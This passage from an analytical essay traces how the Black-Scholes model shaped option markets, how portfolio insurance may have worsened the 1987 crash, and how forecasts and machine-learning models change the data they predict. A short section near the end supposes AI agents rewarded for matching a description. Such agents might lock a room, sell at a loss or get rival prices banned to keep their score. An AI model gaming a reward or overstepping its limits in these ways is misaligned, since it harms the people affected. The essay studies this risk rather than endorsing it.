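Mark Rubinstein, a financial economist who had traded options, designed a test that avoids the problem. *Nonparametric Tests of Alternative Option Pricing Models Using All Reported Trades* (Rubinstein, 1981) used the Chicago exchange's records for its 30 most active option classes from August 1976 to August 1978. Rubinstein took pairs of options on the same stock at matching times, found the single volatility that brought the model closest to both prices, and measured the remaining error.

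The raw records needed extensive cleaning, as MacKenzie (2006) describes in *An Engine, Not a Camera*. Rubinstein discarded records from the first and last 1,000 seconds of each trading day, because early trades often filled orders left over from the day before, and traders made some late trades only to influence the deposits they had to keep with the exchange. He also had to average option prices, because the same option could trade at several prices while the stock price stayed the same. For instance, with Polaroid's stock at $37.50, one July call with a strike price of $40 sold at $3.25, eight sold at $3.375 and one sold at $3.50.

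For options with the same expiration but different strike prices, the model was typically off by about 2%, though some deviations were much larger. On the Polaroid call, 2% would be about 7 cents, less than the 12.5 cents between the recorded trades. For options on stock indices, which began trading in 1983, the typical deviation later fell to about 1%. Some of the remaining errors were systematic. Rubinstein found that calls close to expiration, with strike prices above the stock price, cost more relative to other calls than the model predicts.

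This is a remarkably good fit by the standards of social science, but Rubinstein's test was narrower than the earlier ones. Black and Scholes had compared the level of prices with the model, using their own estimates of volatility, while Rubinstein tested whether option prices were consistent with one another. If every option on a stock had an implied volatility of 30% while the stock's true volatility was 20%, they would all be far too expensive, and the model would still pass his test. The figures of 30–40% and 2% therefore don't measure the same error at two dates.

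### Black's price sheets

MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, argue that the Black-Scholes theory succeeded because traders used it for arbitrage and because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate. They reject the idea that it succeeded by discovering patterns already in the prices.

Floor traders in Chicago made deals by shouting and hand signals, and could lose a good trade in the few seconds a programmable calculator took. So Black sold them printed sheets of option values, computed every month for all the options on the American exchanges. In 1975 a subscription covering 100 stocks, with three volatility estimates for each, cost $300 a month, and traders could share one and photocopy it. For a range of stock prices, a sheet gave the value of each option on successive Fridays, with its delta in smaller figures. Traders carried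 the sheets onto the floor rolled up tightly so that only the rows they needed showed.

Many used the sheets for "spreading". They looked for two options on the same stock, one cheap by the model and the other expensive, then bought the cheap one and sold the expensive one. They chose the quantities by the deltas to protect themselves against moves in the stock. In an example from Black's instructions to subscribers, a January option had a delta of 15 and an April option had a delta of 30, so the spread used two January contracts for each April one.

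Suppose two calls on one stock expire on the same day, and their prices imply volatilities of 18% and 24%. Spreaders would buy the first call, which is relatively cheap, and sell the second. Their buying raises the first call's price and their selling lowers the second's, so the two implied volatilities move closer together. The Black-Scholes model predicts a flat line on a graph of implied volatility against strike price, and spreading makes the actual line flatter.

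Rubinstein's test measured how far prices departed from this flat line, and spreaders made money from the same departures. Neither the test nor spreading needed a very accurate estimate of volatility. Spreading could therefore explain why the model passed, although MacKenzie describes the evidence as circumstantial. No one recorded which trades came from the sheets and how far each moved the price.

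Black's sheets also followed the market, because he based his volatility estimates partly on the current prices of options, as well as on ten years of stock prices. When the Pacific Stock Exchange began trading options in San Francisco in April 1976, Rubinstein walked up to the busiest crowd of traders, compared the screen with a sheet and found the same prices on both. "I said to myself, 'academics have triumphed'", he recalled. Some of the agreement may have come from Black correcting his list to fit the market, as Anscombe's detective would.

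Spreading brings option prices into line with one another but does little to lower them when they are all too high. Competition among sellers could lower them, because anyone with enough money for the required deposit can write (create and sell) new options. Traders who trusted the model wrote more options whenever prices were above its values, and sellers who thought those values too low had to match their prices or lose business. Gary Gastineau, who wrote a leading handbook for options traders, doubted the model and warned in 1975 that its wide use might depress and distort prices. In 1979 he nevertheless recommended Black's sheets to the average investor, having kept the details of his own model for private clients.

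Buyers who thought the model's values were too low could in principle have pushed prices back up, but MacKenzie suggests they had less money than the sellers. In the early years, options buyers seem to have been mostly private individuals, while the institutions that took part were sellers.

The firms that guaranteed traders' deals gave even sceptics a reason to consult the model. If a trader went bankrupt, the guarantor had to pay, so it wanted to know how much risk each trader was taking. It could measure this quickly by adding up the model's deltas for all of a trader's positions in a stock. The firms may not have supervised traders strictly, since a trader who disliked the supervision could move to a more relaxed guarantor.

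The distinction between conforming and forcing is blurry here because a market price consists of what traders do. A trader who quotes the price on the sheet is conforming to the model. If this takes so much business from rivals that they have to quote the same price, it also forces them to conform.

### From gambling to hedging

Options had long had a bad reputation. Britain banned them in 1734 and France in 1806, though people widely ignored both bans, and Illinois outlawed them in 1874. An option costs much less than the stock, so it is a cheap way to bet on the stock's price, and American regulators in the 1960s still saw options as little more than that.

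The replicating portfolio gave people a way to explain options as something other than gambling. A seller who holds the right number of shares isn't betting on whether the stock will rise or fall, and the price of the option is roughly what it costs to maintain the hedge. Burton Rissman, the Chicago exchange's former counsel, told MacKenzie that Black-Scholes "was really what enabled the exchange to thrive". He thought it was why the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, came to see options as useful, and he said he never heard anyone call them gambling again.

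Rissman was recalling events from more than 25 years earlier. The dates also limit how much the model can explain, since the exchange opened before the 1973 paper appeared. Millo's *Creation of a market network* traces how the SEC came to accept the exchange between 1968 and 1973, as the regulator and people in the market formed a dense network of connections. The model probably did more to help the exchange grow than to get it approved.

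Earlier booms in options had tended to collapse, arguably because options were so expensive that buyers could seldom exercise them at a profit. A formula for pricing options and a way to hedge them gave sellers the confidence to charge less. Heavier trading on an organised exchange then lowered the cost of each trade, so traders could profit from price discrepancies that had been too small to exploit in New York.

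### A borrowing rule based on the model

The replicating portfolio in the example requires a loan of $53.23 for every $63.68 of stock. Regulation T limited how much of a stock purchase an investor could finance with borrowed money, so a trader who sold many calls would have needed a lot of cash to hedge them.

Regulators later relaxed the rule for market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell options throughout the day. Market makers could buy stock entirely on credit if their holdings stayed close to the model's theoretical hedge. For example, a market maker who had sold 100 calls, each on one share and with a delta of 0.637, could borrow the full price of about 64 shares. Regulators were therefore using the model to decide who could borrow, and this made the model's assumption that traders can buy stock entirely on credit true for market makers. MacKenzie calls this "a delightfully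 direct loop of performativity".

This is the clearest example of the world changing to fit the model, because the rule itself used the delta. But the exemption was narrow, since other investors still faced the old limits. It also covered only how much market makers could borrow, and did not ensure that they borrowed at the riskless rate, as the model assumes.

### Cheaper trading

The model's other assumptions about markets also became more realistic, often for reasons that had little to do with the model. The New York Stock Exchange abolished fixed commissions on May 1, 1975, after a long political battle, and the cost of trading stock fell quickly. Short selling gradually lost the stigma it had carried since the 1930s. Pension funds became willing to lend their stock for extra income, which made short selling somewhat cheaper.

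The largest change came in 1982, when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced futures on the Standard and Poor's 500, an index of large American companies. A futures contract commits one side to buy and the other to sell at a set price on a set date. Buying one was much like buying stock in every company in the index, but with low fees and almost entirely on credit. Selling one was equivalent to selling all those stocks short, without having to borrow them. When options on stock indices arrived the following year, anyone who sold them could hedge in conditions fairly close to those Black and Scholes had assumed. The closer fit that Rubinstein found for index options may have come as much from these futures as from people using the model.

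In their book, MacKenzie and colleagues attribute these changes mainly to new technology, the growing influence of free-market economics, and the political shift that brought Ronald Reagan to power in 1980. The model played a larger part inside investment banks. A big bank holds many contracts whose risks partly cancel out, and it uses the model and its descendants to calculate the remaining risk. It has to hedge only that remainder, so it can trade almost as if trading cost nothing.

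### MacKenzie's test for performativity

MacKenzie distinguishes several levels of performativity because using a theory may have no effect, and even when it has one, the theory may not become more accurate.

Generic performativity means only that people outside universities use some piece of economics, such as a theory, a procedure or a set of data. Traders consulted Black's sheets, which is enough to meet this definition.

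Effective performativity means that this use affects what happens. Implied volatility is a good example, since nobody can calculate it without a pricing model. The trading firm O'Connor and Associates had traders on several exchanges report the implied volatilities on offer. Its headquarters could then compare options on two oil companies at, say, 15% and 13% and decide which to buy. The firm could hardly have coordinated its traders this way using a long list of prices for different strikes and dates.

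Barnesian performativity means that using a model makes the world more like the model. MacKenzie names it after Barry Barnes, a sociologist who studied beliefs that become true because people act on them. For instance, paper is money if people treat it as money. MacKenzie also allows for the opposite, counterperformativity, in which using a model makes it less accurate.

MacKenzie looks for Barnesian performativity by comparing prices and market conditions before and after people adopt a model. A move towards the model is evidence consistent with performativity, but it "does not prove performativity", because something else might have caused the move. He expects certainty to be elusive and treats this as an ordinary question about historical causes, which evidence can help answer but not settle.

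The Chicago history passes this test. Between 1973 and the mid-1980s, prices moved towards the model, and so did borrowing rules, commissions and short selling. But traders got the model and a centralised exchange at almost the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Mixon (2009) compared modern options with those of the nineteenth century and found that price levels now fit the model much better. He also found that implied volatility dropped sharply, relative to the actual volatility of stocks, as soon as the Chicago exchange opened. Traders like Gladstein, who had the model on the first day, might have caused some of this drop, but so might open competition among the exchange's many sellers, whatever formula they used.

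The borrowing rule is easier to judge, because the model's delta determined who qualified. For spreading, the method is known, many people used it, and the result was of the kind it should produce. The model probably contributed little to the fall in commissions. The before-and-after comparison gives the same result for all three, so telling them apart requires knowing the mechanism.

MacKenzie doesn't think that every formula would have come true if traders had used it. If Black and Scholes had made a mistake in their algebra and published half the correct price, the call in the example would have come out at $5.22. If traders had believed that price, anyone could have bought calls at $5.22, sold the replicating portfolio short for $10.45, and kept the difference. Those purchases would have driven the price back up. Prices could stay near the model's correct values for years because traders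 had no such easy profit to make by moving them away. That depended on stocks moving roughly as the model assumes, which they did until the crash of October 1987.

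## Where the model stopped fitting, and what critics dispute

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones industrial average, an index of large American companies, fell 22.6%, its worst one-day fall ever. The Standard and Poor's 500 fell about 20%, while futures on that index, which normally moved with it, fell 29%.

The Black-Scholes model assumes that stock prices follow a lognormal random walk, which gives the fall in the futures a probability of about $10^{-160}$. MacKenzie takes the figure from Rubinstein and another financial economist, Jens Jackwerth, and a rough calculation gives about the same result. At a volatility of 20% a year, a typical daily move is about 1.26%. A fall of 29% lowers the logarithm of the price by 0.34, about 27 times the typical daily move, and a bell curve gives a fall of 27 standard deviations a probability of roughly $10^{-160}$. Doubling the volatility to 40% raises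 the probability only to about $10^{-42}$, still far too small to expect even one such fall in the age of the universe, which is less than $10^{13}$ days.

The crash also nearly closed the exchanges. Traders who lost money on a normal day at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange owed the winners about $120 million. On the night of the crash they owed about twenty times as much, and in the morning the exchange's bank was still waiting for $400 million. MacKenzie recounts that the bank agreed to cover the missing money three minutes before trading was due to start.

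Option prices stopped fitting the model after that. Before the crash, options on the same index with the same expiration had roughly the same implied volatility at every strike price, as Rubinstein had found in the 1970s. Afterwards, options with low strike prices had higher implied volatilities, a pattern traders call the volatility skew, which has persisted since. Suppose an index stands at 100, the interest rate is 5%, and a one-year put gives the right to sell at 80. The put costs $0.69 at an implied volatility of 20% and $2.56 at 30%.

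### Selling because prices have fallen

Traders' use of the model may have made the crash worse. Puts, which protect investors against a fall, were expensive, but in 1976 the economist Hayne Leland realised that investors could copy one by trading the stock according to the model. During the 1980s boom, many large institutions paid Leland's firm and its competitors for this service, called portfolio insurance.

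The copy requires the investor to sell as the price falls. In the earlier example, the stock has a price of $100 and a volatility of 20%, and the interest rate is 5%. To get the protection of a one-year put with a strike price of $100, an investor following the model holds 0.64 of a share for each share insured and keeps the rest in cash. If the price drops to $90, the holding should be 0.43 of a share, and at $80 it should be 0.22. A sudden 20% fall therefore means selling about two-thirds of the stock.

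The model assumes that people can trade without affecting the price, which is nearly true for one small investor. When many institutions follow the same rule, their sales lower the price, and the rule then requires them to sell more. Traders call this a gamma trap, after the Greek letter for the rate at which delta changes. Leland recalled his firm's futures trader warning on the day of the crash that making all the required sales would send prices to zero.

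In New Left Review, MacKenzie and the literary theorist Bamford treat the crash as a possible case of counterperformativity, in which using a model makes the world less like the model. They qualify this with "to the extent that" portfolio insurers made the crash worse, because nobody has established how much they did, and MacKenzie thinks it may be impossible to determine.

Spreaders and portfolio insurers both relied on the model's deltas. Spreaders traded options, which brought option prices closer to the model's. Portfolio insurers, however, sold stock after it had fallen, which made large falls in stock prices more likely than the model implied.

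Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, gives a simple mathematical example of a forecast that loses accuracy through use. A signal *H* predicts an outcome, and as long as nobody acts on it, the outcome equals *H* plus random noise. A bold forecaster predicts *H* and a timid one predicts 0.25*H*. When people trade on a forecast, their trades push the outcome the other way:

$$Y = H - \gamma\alpha\,cH + \text{noise}$$

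Here *c* is 1 for the bold forecast and 0.25 for the timid one, α measures how widely people have adopted the forecast, and γ is the strength of the effect. With a noise variance of 0.25, the bold forecast starts with an average squared error of 0.25, and the timid one starts with 0.81. Once γα exceeds 0.6, the bold forecast has the larger error. At γ = 1.35 and full adoption (α = 1), its error is 2.07 and the timid forecast's is 0.42.

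Schmitt also proves that data collected before anyone acts on a forecast cannot show how strong such an effect will be, because the data look the same whether the effect is weak or strong. If so, no amount of stock-price data from before portfolio insurance could have shown how it would affect the market.

### Ratings and margin calls

MacKenzie and Bamford find another kind of counterperformativity in the banking crisis of 2007–08. Credit-rating agencies used mathematical models to grade securities made from bundles of loans, and let the banks that built the securities download the models. Riskier loans pay more interest, so a bank could earn more by finding the highest-yielding bundle that still got the rating it needed, which was usually close to the riskiest such bundle. Some firms had software to automate the search.

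The mix of ratings stayed much the same while the loans got worse. Standard & Poor's 2006 model assumed default rates for securities based on subprime mortgages, and the actual rates were around a hundred times higher. MacKenzie and Bamford consider the assumptions reasonable given experience up to then, but argue that banks used the model to build securities that made its assumptions false.

The Options Clearing Corporation, by contrast, adopted a model hoping to make the world less like it. The corporation guarantees every option traded on an American exchange, so it requires deposits, called margin, from the firms that handle the trades. It used to set margin with a model based on the bell curve. Suppose such a model uses data from the last 100 days, and daily moves have been about 1%. If the market then falls 20% in one day, the estimated standard deviation jumps from 1% to 2.2%, and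 required deposits more than double. Firms short of cash may have to sell assets to pay, which can push prices down further.

The corporation therefore switched to a family of distributions that the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had proposed for prices in the 1960s. A parameter called alpha determines how common extreme moves are. When alpha is 2, the distribution is the bell curve, and at lower values extreme moves are so frequent that the variance is infinite. The corporation's researchers chose an alpha of about 1.65. Because this model already allows for crashes, one more crash hardly changes its estimates, and margin doesn't suddenly jump. MacKenzie and Bamford call this "deliberate counterperformativity" because the corporation assumed that crashes were likely in order to make them less likely. Their evidence is about what the corporation intended, and they don't measure whether it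 worked.

### Why a wrong formula would not have lasted

MacKenzie argues that if an algebra mistake had made the formula give half or double the correct price, traders who used it would have lost money steadily, and others could have made nearly riskless profits from them.

A doubled formula would price the call in the earlier example at $20.90. A trader could then sell the call, buy the replicating portfolio for $10.45 and keep the other $10.45. As more traders did this, their selling would bring the price down.

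For some stock prices, people could profit without knowing anything about replicating portfolios. Here the call still has a strike price of $100 and a year to run, and its holder can use it at any time:

| Mistake | Stock price | Correct value | Mistaken price | What anyone could do | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | $120 | $26.17 | $13.08 | Buy the call, use it to buy the stock for $100, and sell the stock | $6.92 |
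| Doubled | $200 | $104.88 | $209.76 | Sell the call, buy the stock, and hand it over if the holder asks for it | At least $9.76 |

Smaller mistakes could last much longer. If everyone assumed a volatility of 30% when the true figure was 20%, the original call would sell for $14.23 instead of $10.45. A trader who suspected this could sell calls and hedge them, but would lose money if volatility rose above 30%. Trading costs also help mistakes last, as they did in the New York options market of the 1960s.

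So a template for other people's behavior holds only if they don't gain by departing from it, or if someone stops them. A formula can meet this condition without being exactly right.

The condition may also explain why spreading did not remove the skew. Before the crash, selling an option that looked expensive by the model seemed a fairly safe way to make money. After it, a trader who sold low-strike puts could expect small gains in most months and possible bankruptcy in the next crash. MacKenzie notes that the skew is larger than the true frequency of extreme price moves can explain. He tentatively suggests that the skew is the options market's collective defense against another crisis.

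### What "performative" means

The word "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for utterances, such as "I promise," that do something instead of reporting something. Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects that economic models don't work like this. Saying "I promise" is the act of promising, not a cause of it. Publishing an option formula affects prices only after people learn it, believe it and trade on it, which is an ordinary chain of causes. Mäki adds that a promise to pay 100 euros is a promise of exactly that amount, while prices only come closer to a model.

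MacKenzie had already renamed his strongest category from "Austinian" to "Barnesian", and in New Left Review he and Bamford accept the main point. They say their conclusions are tentative because they are studying causes and effects.

Mäki's objection therefore concerns the word more than the history. But the distinction is useful for templates, because declaring some descriptions can make them true. In an example MacKenzie borrows from Barnes, an absolute monarch makes Robin Hood an outlaw by calling him one. If the library's template were "the reading room is closed" and the robot had authority to close it, announcing this would make it true, but no announcement could make the room silent.

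### Did the model ever fit?

*On Performativity* (Brisset, 2017) argues that the Black-Scholes model never became self-fulfilling, and that the 1987 crash proves the financial world never fitted the theory behind it. The argument is right about stock prices. In 1973, extreme moves were already more common than a lognormal random walk predicts, and traders' use of the model did not make them rarer.

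But Rubinstein tested whether options on the same stock had consistent prices. They largely did in the late 1970s, and the crash doesn't change that. Both claims can be true, since option prices could follow the model as long as traders ignored the possibility of a crash. MacKenzie himself says the good fit was temporary.

Another possibility is that the formula was correct and traders took a few years to learn it. MacKenzie replies that the fit got worse again after 1987, which would be odd if traders had been learning the right answer. This reply isn't decisive, because traders might have learned the formula in the 1970s and its main weakness in 1987. But the worse fit does show that they hadn't reached a final answer in between.

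### Option pricing in 1896

Traders also had sensible ways to price options long before the formula. Sotiropoulos and Rutterford (2014), in *Performativity and Financial Markets*, describe an 1896 pamphlet by Leonard Higgins on the London options market. Higgins explained how to turn a call into a put by selling the stock, and how to price a "put-and-call", which combines a put and a call at the same strike price. He used seven years of weekly prices to calculate each stock's average move over periods from a week to three months, and took that average as the basic value. He then added 1/8% each for the dealer's working costs, interest and other risks, and 1/2% for profit.

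Higgins's basic value is very close to the modern one. For a $100 stock with 20% volatility, the average move over three months is about $7.98 if prices follow a lognormal random walk with no trend. The Black-Scholes price of the put-and-call is also $7.98 at an interest rate of zero. If Higgins's additions are percentages of the stock price, they raise his price to about $8.85.

This weakens the idea that traders needed Black and Scholes to connect option prices with volatility. It has less bearing on the pattern Rubinstein tested, because London dealers had little reason to compare prices across strikes. They mostly sold options with strike prices close to the current stock price, and buyers kept them until they expired. Mixon also found that nineteenth-century price levels fit the model much less well than modern ones, which suggests that London dealers often charged more than their methods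 required.

Sotiropoulos and Rutterford defend performativity despite the London evidence. They argue that markets depend on many kinds of knowledge, including practical rules like Higgins's, so nobody should expect one academic model to shape prices alone. This is a reasonable description of markets but less helpful as a defense of the theory, because if every kind of knowledge counts, it is hard to think of any market behavior that would be evidence against performativity.

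### Two auctions

Some economists have tried to build markets instead of waiting for traders to adopt their models. The standard example is a strawberry auction that opened in 1981 at Fontaines-en-Sologne in France. The sociologist Marie-France Garcia-Parpet studied it as an approximate version of the textbook model of perfect competition. In that model, goods are uniform, everyone knows the prices, anyone can enter or leave, and no one is big enough to set the price.

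As Santos and Rodrigues (2009) summarize the case, the auction replaced personal dealings between growers and buyers with impersonal ones. Sellers displayed their batches side by side in a warehouse, and bidding started high and came down. The sociologist Michel Callon argues that this setup explains why people in the warehouse behaved like the calculating individuals of economic theory.

The auction's organizers deliberately changed the building and the rules to fit their description of a market. Santos and Rodrigues doubt that such arrangements change people very much. Someone who calculates carefully in a room designed for calculating may not do so elsewhere.

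Santos and Rodrigues spend longer on the auctions that the US Federal Communications Commission began in 1994 to sell licenses for radio frequencies. Game theorists helped design the auctions and took the credit for building them, and Callon counted them as another case of performativity. Santos and Rodrigues disagree, mainly because no theory described the auction that the designers built. A license may be worth more or less to a company that also holds a neighboring one, and most auction theory left this out. The designers combined pieces of theory with laboratory experiments and guesswork, so there was no complete description for the market to match.

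The auctions also missed their broader goal of giving licenses to the companies that valued them most. They raised billions of dollars, but some winners couldn't pay, and many licenses meant for small businesses went to firms financed by large telephone companies. Companies hired their own game theorists to lobby over the rules and plan their bids. The game theorist Paul Milgrom said on CNN that Pacific Bell expected to win licenses in California. Santos and Rodrigues describe this statement as an attempt to discourage rival bidders.

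Santos and Rodrigues conclude that market engineers have to control what participants do outside the auction as well as inside it. This fits the condition on templates above, since the companies profited by departing from the design and the regulator failed to stop them. Santos and Rodrigues still find MacKenzie and Millo's account of option prices convincing, but consider it exceptional.

### A simulation of market makers

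It is hard to tell from history how much a model moved prices. A simulation avoids this difficulty because its builders decide what affects what. Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025), in *Performative Market Making*, simulated a market in which prices respond to the model that traders use. Their general equation for the price *s* is

$$ds(t)=\big(r(t)-\epsilon\,s(t)\big)\,dt+\sigma\,dW(t)$$

where *r* is the value the model gives, ε controls how the price responds, and the last term is random noise. The model is a standard rule for market makers:

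$$r = s-\gamma q\sigma^2(T-t)$$

Here *q* is how much stock the market maker holds, γ is how cautious the market maker is, and *T* − *t* is the time left in the session. A market maker who holds a lot of stock values it below the market price and tries to sell. Putting this rule into the price equation, with ξ = ε − 1, gives

$$ds=\big[-\gamma\sigma^2q(T-t)-\xi s\big]\,dt+\sigma\,dW$$

The price now falls when the market maker holds stock and rises when the market maker is short. The term −ξ*s* also pulls the price towards zero, so *s* makes most sense as the distance from some reference price.

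Kleitsikas and colleagues compared the standard rule with a symmetric strategy, which always quotes evenly around the market price, and with a strategy that takes the feedback into account. These are the average profits for a moderately cautious market maker over 1,000 runs, with standard deviations:

| ξ | Standard rule | Symmetric quotes | Aware of the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 61.1 ± 6.3 | 80.0 ± 13.5 | 62.0 ± 6.2 |
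| 5 | 61.3 ± 6.5 | 79.1 ± 9.5 | 78.7 ± 5.9 |
| 20 | 61.2 ± 6.3 | 79.8 ± 7.0 | 81.6 ± 5.5 |

When ξ is large, the aware trader earns about 1.33 times as much as one using the standard rule. A trader can get most of that gain by ignoring the rule and quoting symmetrically. The main benefit of awareness over symmetric quoting is steadier profits.

The simulation shows that if prices move towards models, the movements can be predictable enough for someone else to exploit. It isn't evidence that real prices move this way, because its price equation assumes they do. It also can't show whether the exploitation would weaken the effect, as arbitrage would with a wrong formula, because the aware trader's trades don't enter the equation.

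### Traders earned profits, not match scores

Option prices moved towards the model although nobody rewarded traders for matching it. A spreader earned money by finding a gap between prices and the model, and had nothing left to do once the gap closed. An agent whose reward is a match score earns more the longer the gap stays closed so, unlike a spreader, it has a reason to keep other people from reopening it.

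The profit motive also protected the market from bad formulas, because losses would make a trader give them up. Suppose instead that an agent were rewarded for keeping the call in the example at the halved price of $5.22. Unless the designer had included losses in the reward, the agent could offer to sell the call to anyone at that price, losing about $5.23 each time, and keep a perfect score until its money ran out. It might also score well by getting other prices banned.

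The same goes for a template that nobody wants to come true. As a precaution, the Options Clearing Corporation used a model in which the market crashed often. If an agent were rewarded for making prices match that model's distribution, it would lose reward whenever the market stayed calm for too long.

The banks that built securities to get a particular rating are a closer analogy, because they earned fees for reaching a score. They reached it by choosing loans that the rating models overrated. In the terms used for the library, the rating was a record that kept matching the template while the loans it described got worse.

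The two cases also differ in scale. Prices moved towards the model because many traders used it, and few of them could have moved the market alone, whereas the library's robot can lock the door by itself.

Some of the history still applies to agents. People can push the world towards a description without intending to, so removing an explicit reward for matching would not rule out the effect. Their actions can also push the world away from the description, as portfolio insurance may have done, and the harm can take years to appear. Portfolio insurers had little reason to change their method while the market was rising, and an agent that learned only from those years would have had no more reason to.

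## Predictions that change what they predict

Portfolio insurers relied on a model of stock prices, and their sales may have made prices fit that model less well. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this could happen to any economic forecast. People act on a forecast published by someone they trust, and their actions may make the economy depart from it. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), he concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could never make such forecasts work.

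A forecast is a description, and its error measures how badly the world matches it. A forecaster can therefore reduce the error by describing the world better or by changing the world.

### When a public forecast can still be correct

Grunberg and Modigliani replied to this kind of pessimism in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). They separated private predictions, which the forecaster keeps secret, from public ones, which can alter events. They then asked whether a forecaster who allows for people's reactions can publish a forecast that still comes true. The social scientist Herbert Simon studied the same question for election forecasts that year.

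Suppose a candidate would get 56% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to support an underdog, so a published forecast of *P* changes the candidate's share to *R*(*P*) = 0.75 − 0.5*P*. If a newspaper forecasts 56%, the candidate gets 47%. If it forecasts 50%, the candidate gets 50%. The 50% forecast is a fixed point, meaning that *R*(*P*) = *P*, so it is correct even though publishing it changed the result.

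Simon's argument that a fixed point exists can be shown with a simple graph. The horizontal axis shows the forecast and the vertical axis shows the result, both from 0 to 1, and the two are equal along the diagonal. The line showing *R* starts on the left edge of the square, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the line is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a fixed point. When a forecast covers several quantities, such as many prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion.

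The argument assumes that the result stays within limits and that *R* is continuous, so a slightly different forecast never makes the result jump. Real results do jump slightly, because votes come in whole numbers, but this hardly matters if voters change their minds one at a time. A jump matters much more if thousands of voters stay at home as soon as the forecast passes 50%.

A correct forecast may also exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole function *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast. He also describes Rothschild's 1964 extension of their analysis to farm prices, in which a perfect public forecast lets the price settle but an imperfect one keeps it from ever reaching equilibrium. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability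 of economic events*, found that even in a well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

Palacio-Vera's own model has two kinds of people: "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. The forecaster doesn't need to know how much people believe the forecast, because people revise their expectations after each mistake. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't.

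Trackers also show that accuracy alone may not determine which forecast to publish. Suppose all depositors will withdraw their money if they expect a run, and will otherwise leave it in the bank. The forecasts "everyone will withdraw" and "nobody will withdraw" would each prove correct if depositors believed them, so a forecaster who chooses between them decides whether the bank survives.

### Models that change their own data

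The economists considered one forecast of one total. A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and the people it learns from may already have reacted to its earlier predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to borrowers it thinks likely to default, which then makes them more likely to default.

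Let θ stand for the model's adjustable settings, *z* for one example (such as a borrower's details and whether the borrower defaulted), and ℓ(*z*; θ) for the model's loss on that example, meaning a number that is larger for worse predictions. Ordinary machine learning assumes that examples come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map *D*(θ), which gives the distribution that results from using the model with settings θ. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data its own use produces:

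$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other settings have a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other settings have a lower loss on the data that it produced:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The definitions differ in the data used to score a rival model. Stability uses the data people produce under the current model, while optimality uses the data they would produce if the bank switched to the rival.

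### Sixty percent or a hundred

A variant of Perdomo and colleagues' coin-toss example makes this concrete. A bank forecasts that a borrower will default with probability *t*, and sets the interest rate accordingly. The true probability of default is then *q* = 0.3 + 0.5*t*, so it is 30% if the bank forecasts 0% and 80% if the bank forecasts 100%. The forecaster pays a squared-error charge, which is (1 − *t*)² if the borrower defaults and *t*² otherwise. The expected loss is

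$$q(1-t)^2+(1-q)t^2=q-2qt+t^2=0.30-0.10\,t$$

The stable forecast equals the true probability, so *t* = 0.3 + 0.5*t*, which gives 60% and an expected loss of 0.24. But the expected loss keeps falling as *t* rises, so the optimal forecast is 100%, with a loss of 0.20. The true probability is then only 80%, which is 20 percentage points below the forecast.

This seems odd until one separates the loss into two parts:

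$$(q-t)^2+q(1-q)$$

The first part penalizes the difference between the forecast and the true probability, and the second penalizes uncertainty that no forecast could remove. These are 0 and 0.24 for a forecast of 60%, and 0.04 and 0.16 for a forecast of 100%. Overstating the risk adds 0.04 to the first part, but it makes the borrower's behavior more predictable, which reduces the second by 0.08. Palacio-Vera notes that a forecaster who knew exactly how much people believed a forecast could publish a false one while privately predicting the true result, as the 100% forecaster does here.

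### When retraining settles down

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining their models on recent examples. Perdomo and colleagues study a simple version that finds the best settings for the data the last model produced, puts the new model to use, and repeats. In the bank's case, each new forecast equals the default rate under the old one. If the bank starts at the optimal forecast, this happens:

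| Forecast | Expected loss on the previous data | Default rate after the bank uses it | Actual expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (start) | 80% | 0.200 |
| 80% | 0.160 | 70% | 0.220 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 65% | 0.230 |
| 65% | 0.228 | 62.5% | 0.235 |
| 60% (limit) | 0.240 | 60% | 0.240 |

Each new forecast is the best one for the data the bank has, but it performs worse than the last. The retraining stops at 60% because that forecast is already the best one for the data that result from it. A bank that starts at 0% approaches the same limit, with forecasts of 30%, 45%, 52.5% and so on, but in that case each step lowers the loss.

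Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions:

1. The loss curves upwards in θ everywhere by at least an amount γ, a property called strong convexity.
2. The slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most β as the settings or the data change.
3. The data react weakly enough. A change of one unit in θ moves the distribution by at most ε, and ε is less than γ/β.

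They measure the movement in the third condition by the earth mover's distance, which is how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the bank's case, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance to the stable point halves each round, as the table shows.

Retraining can fail if any of the three conditions does not hold. In one of their examples, an event is certain to happen if the forecast is below 50% and certain not to happen otherwise. A forecast of 0% makes the event happen, so the next forecast is 100%, which prevents it, and the forecasts alternate forever. No forecast is stable, because *R* jumps at 50% and never meets the diagonal in Simon's drawing.

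They also prove that stable and optimal points lie within 2*L*ε/γ of each other if the loss is strongly convex and its value changes at a rate of at most *L* as the data change. For the bank, this bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4. The bound is fairly weak, since forecasts can only run from 0 to 1.

### Learning and steering

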